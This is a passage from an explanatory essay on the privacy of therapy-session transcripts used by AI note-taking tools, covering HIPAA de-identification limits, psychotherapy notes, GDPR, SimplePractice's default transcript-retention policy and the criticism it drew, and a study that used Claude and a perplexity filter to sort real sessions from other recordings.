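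The list works well for a database with a column for each kind of information. It suits conversation less well because, as Quill Therapy Solutions' *Risks of "De-Identified" Therapy Transcripts* points out, clients seldom say many of these things aloud. Few people tell a therapist their IP address. Suppose the man said this:

> Danny died on the ninth of March. I still sit in the car for an hour, and his jacket's in the back. My wife thinks I'm working late at the school.

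Software could easily remove "Danny" and "the ninth of March", but it would probably leave the jacket, the hour in the car, the school and the lie about working late. His wife would recognise him and find out where he had been. A stranger would find it harder to identify him, but models can infer a good deal about a person from such details, as the study of GPT-5.4's guesses found.

The last item on the list, "any other unique identifying characteristic", could be read to include a story like this. But a program would then have to judge which stories are unique. SimplePractice acknowledges that life events in free text might identify someone, and says it screens for and removes "unique stories".

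HIPAA gives extra protection to "psychotherapy notes", which are a therapist's own notes about what was said in a session, kept separate from the rest of the client's record. Most disclosures of these notes require the client's written permission, but some do not, such as those required by other laws. Diagnoses, treatment plans and ordinary progress notes do not qualify as psychotherapy notes.

A stored transcript probably doesn't qualify as psychotherapy notes, because it records the conversation and not the therapist's notes on it. SimplePractice distinguishes the two and excludes psychotherapy notes from the material it retains. A therapist's private notes about a client may therefore have more legal protection than the client's own words.

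European law is stricter in principle. The GDPR prohibits using health data unless an exception applies, such as explicit consent, medical care or certain kinds of research. Talkspace lists "legitimate interests" among its legal bases for European users, but a company's legitimate interests are not enough on their own for health data. The GDPR also treats data as anonymous only if nobody could identify the person by means they are reasonably likely to use. It has no checklist like Safe Harbor, so a transcript could pass Safe Harbor and still count as personal data in Europe.

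### SimplePractice's decision to keep transcripts

SimplePractice's Note Taker records a session, transcribes it and drafts a progress note for the therapist. SimplePractice deletes the audio as soon as the transcript is ready. It also used to delete the transcript once the therapist signed the note or after seven days.

From 17 June 2026, it began keeping de-identified transcripts from therapists who had not opted out. SimplePractice's *Transcript retention FAQs* set out the terms:

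- Therapists who already used Note Taker are opted out unless they choose to join. Those who start using it on or after 17 June are opted in by default.
- Therapists can opt out for all their clients, for one client or for one session.
- SimplePractice separates each transcript from the names of the client, therapist and practice. It cannot find a particular transcript afterwards, so it cannot delete one on request or produce one for a court.
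- Staff use the transcripts to test Note Taker and improve the instructions it gives to an Anthropic model. SimplePractice says that it does not train a model on them and is not building an AI therapist.

The therapist, not the client, controls these settings. SimplePractice provides a guide for clients and a sample consent form, but it advises therapists to ask a lawyer or their licensing board whether they need to change their own forms. A client whose therapist never mentions the default might not know there was anything to refuse.

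The Psychotherapy Action Network warned therapists about re-identification, informed consent and future uses of the data. It argued that companies are likely to see clients' disclosures as "a monetizable asset", according to ClearHealthCosts (2026). Some therapists feared that the transcripts would help create AI to replace them. ClearHealthCosts questioned whether improving Note Taker complied with HIPAA's rule that organisations should use no more health information than a task requires.

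SimplePractice replied that the rule does not apply because the company de-identifies the transcripts before using them to improve Note Taker. It added that it does not sell transcripts and that "No AI system learns directly from session content." If the de-identification works, the legal argument is sound. Using transcripts to improve instructions is also less risky than training a model on them, because a model can memorise and repeat parts of its training text.

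The objection about future uses is harder to answer. A company can revise its policy, as Crisis Text Line did before Loris.ai received its data. And if nobody can find a client's transcript, the client cannot withdraw it. SimplePractice could have avoided much of the dispute by keeping transcripts only when both therapist and client had agreed, though it would have collected fewer transcripts and perhaps a less representative sample.

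In its statement to ClearHealthCosts, published on 9 July 2026, SimplePractice defended the policy and announced no change to the default.

Therapists who work for large organisations may know even less about what happens to recordings. Kaiser Permanente, a large American health provider, uses a tool called Abridge that records appointments, including mental-health sessions, to help clinicians write notes. Therapists told The Markup that Kaiser would not explain how it stored the recordings or who had access to them (*Your medical provider might be recording your mental health care visits*, 2026), so they could not tell clients when asking for consent. Contracts between health systems and AI suppliers differ on whether the supplier may train models on the recordings or transcripts.

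### Recordings that are not sessions

A company with a large collection of recordings may not know how many of them contain therapy. Mor Naim and colleagues examined this with their 22,337 Eleos Health transcripts, which came from 50 programmes between June 2020 and January 2024. The recordings lasted from half a second to more than five hours and included answering machines, hallway conversations and a rap song.

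The team first used information about each organisation to exclude places such as universities that had recorded mock sessions, which removed 25% of the files. It then took a random sample of 850 of the remaining files and used Claude 3 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024, to check whether each was a treatment session. Signs of one included one person sharing experiences while the other listened, therapeutic techniques, and mentions of confidentiality or the next appointment.

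Claude classified 113 of the 850 transcripts, or 13%, as something other than a session. The true share may be higher, because Claude sometimes mistook case-management calls, which deal with practical arrangements, for therapy.

Two graduate students checked a small sample and agreed with each other on 44 transcripts. Claude gave the same answer on 35 of those, which works out to a kappa of about 0.53. The paper's abstract reports a kappa of 0.71 between Claude and experts, but according to the results section, that figure is the agreement between the two students.

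The team also tried a cheaper filter based on perplexity, a measure of how unexpected a piece of text is to a language model:

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × sum of log P(each word, given the words before it))

N is the number of words, or pieces of words, in the passage. If the model gave every word a probability of 1 in 50, the perplexity would be 50. Garbled text should score higher because the model cannot predict it.

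Transcripts that were not sessions did tend to score higher on perplexity, but with the strictest settings the filter caught only 26% of them, and 37% of the transcripts it flagged were sessions. The filter could also remove clients who keep breaking off sentences, because their speech is harder to predict than fluent speech. It might discard the man's unfinished sentence, for example.

Other faults are difficult to repair without the audio, which the team did not have. The paper reports about 8.4 million nouns spoken by clients and only 33,000 by therapists, fewer than two per recording. Therapists say far more than that, so the software may have attributed their words to clients, or the figure may be a mistake. SimplePractice will have a similar problem with its own collection. It deletes the audio as soon as it has a transcript, so nobody will be able to check what a client said if Note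 Taker transcribes it wrongly.
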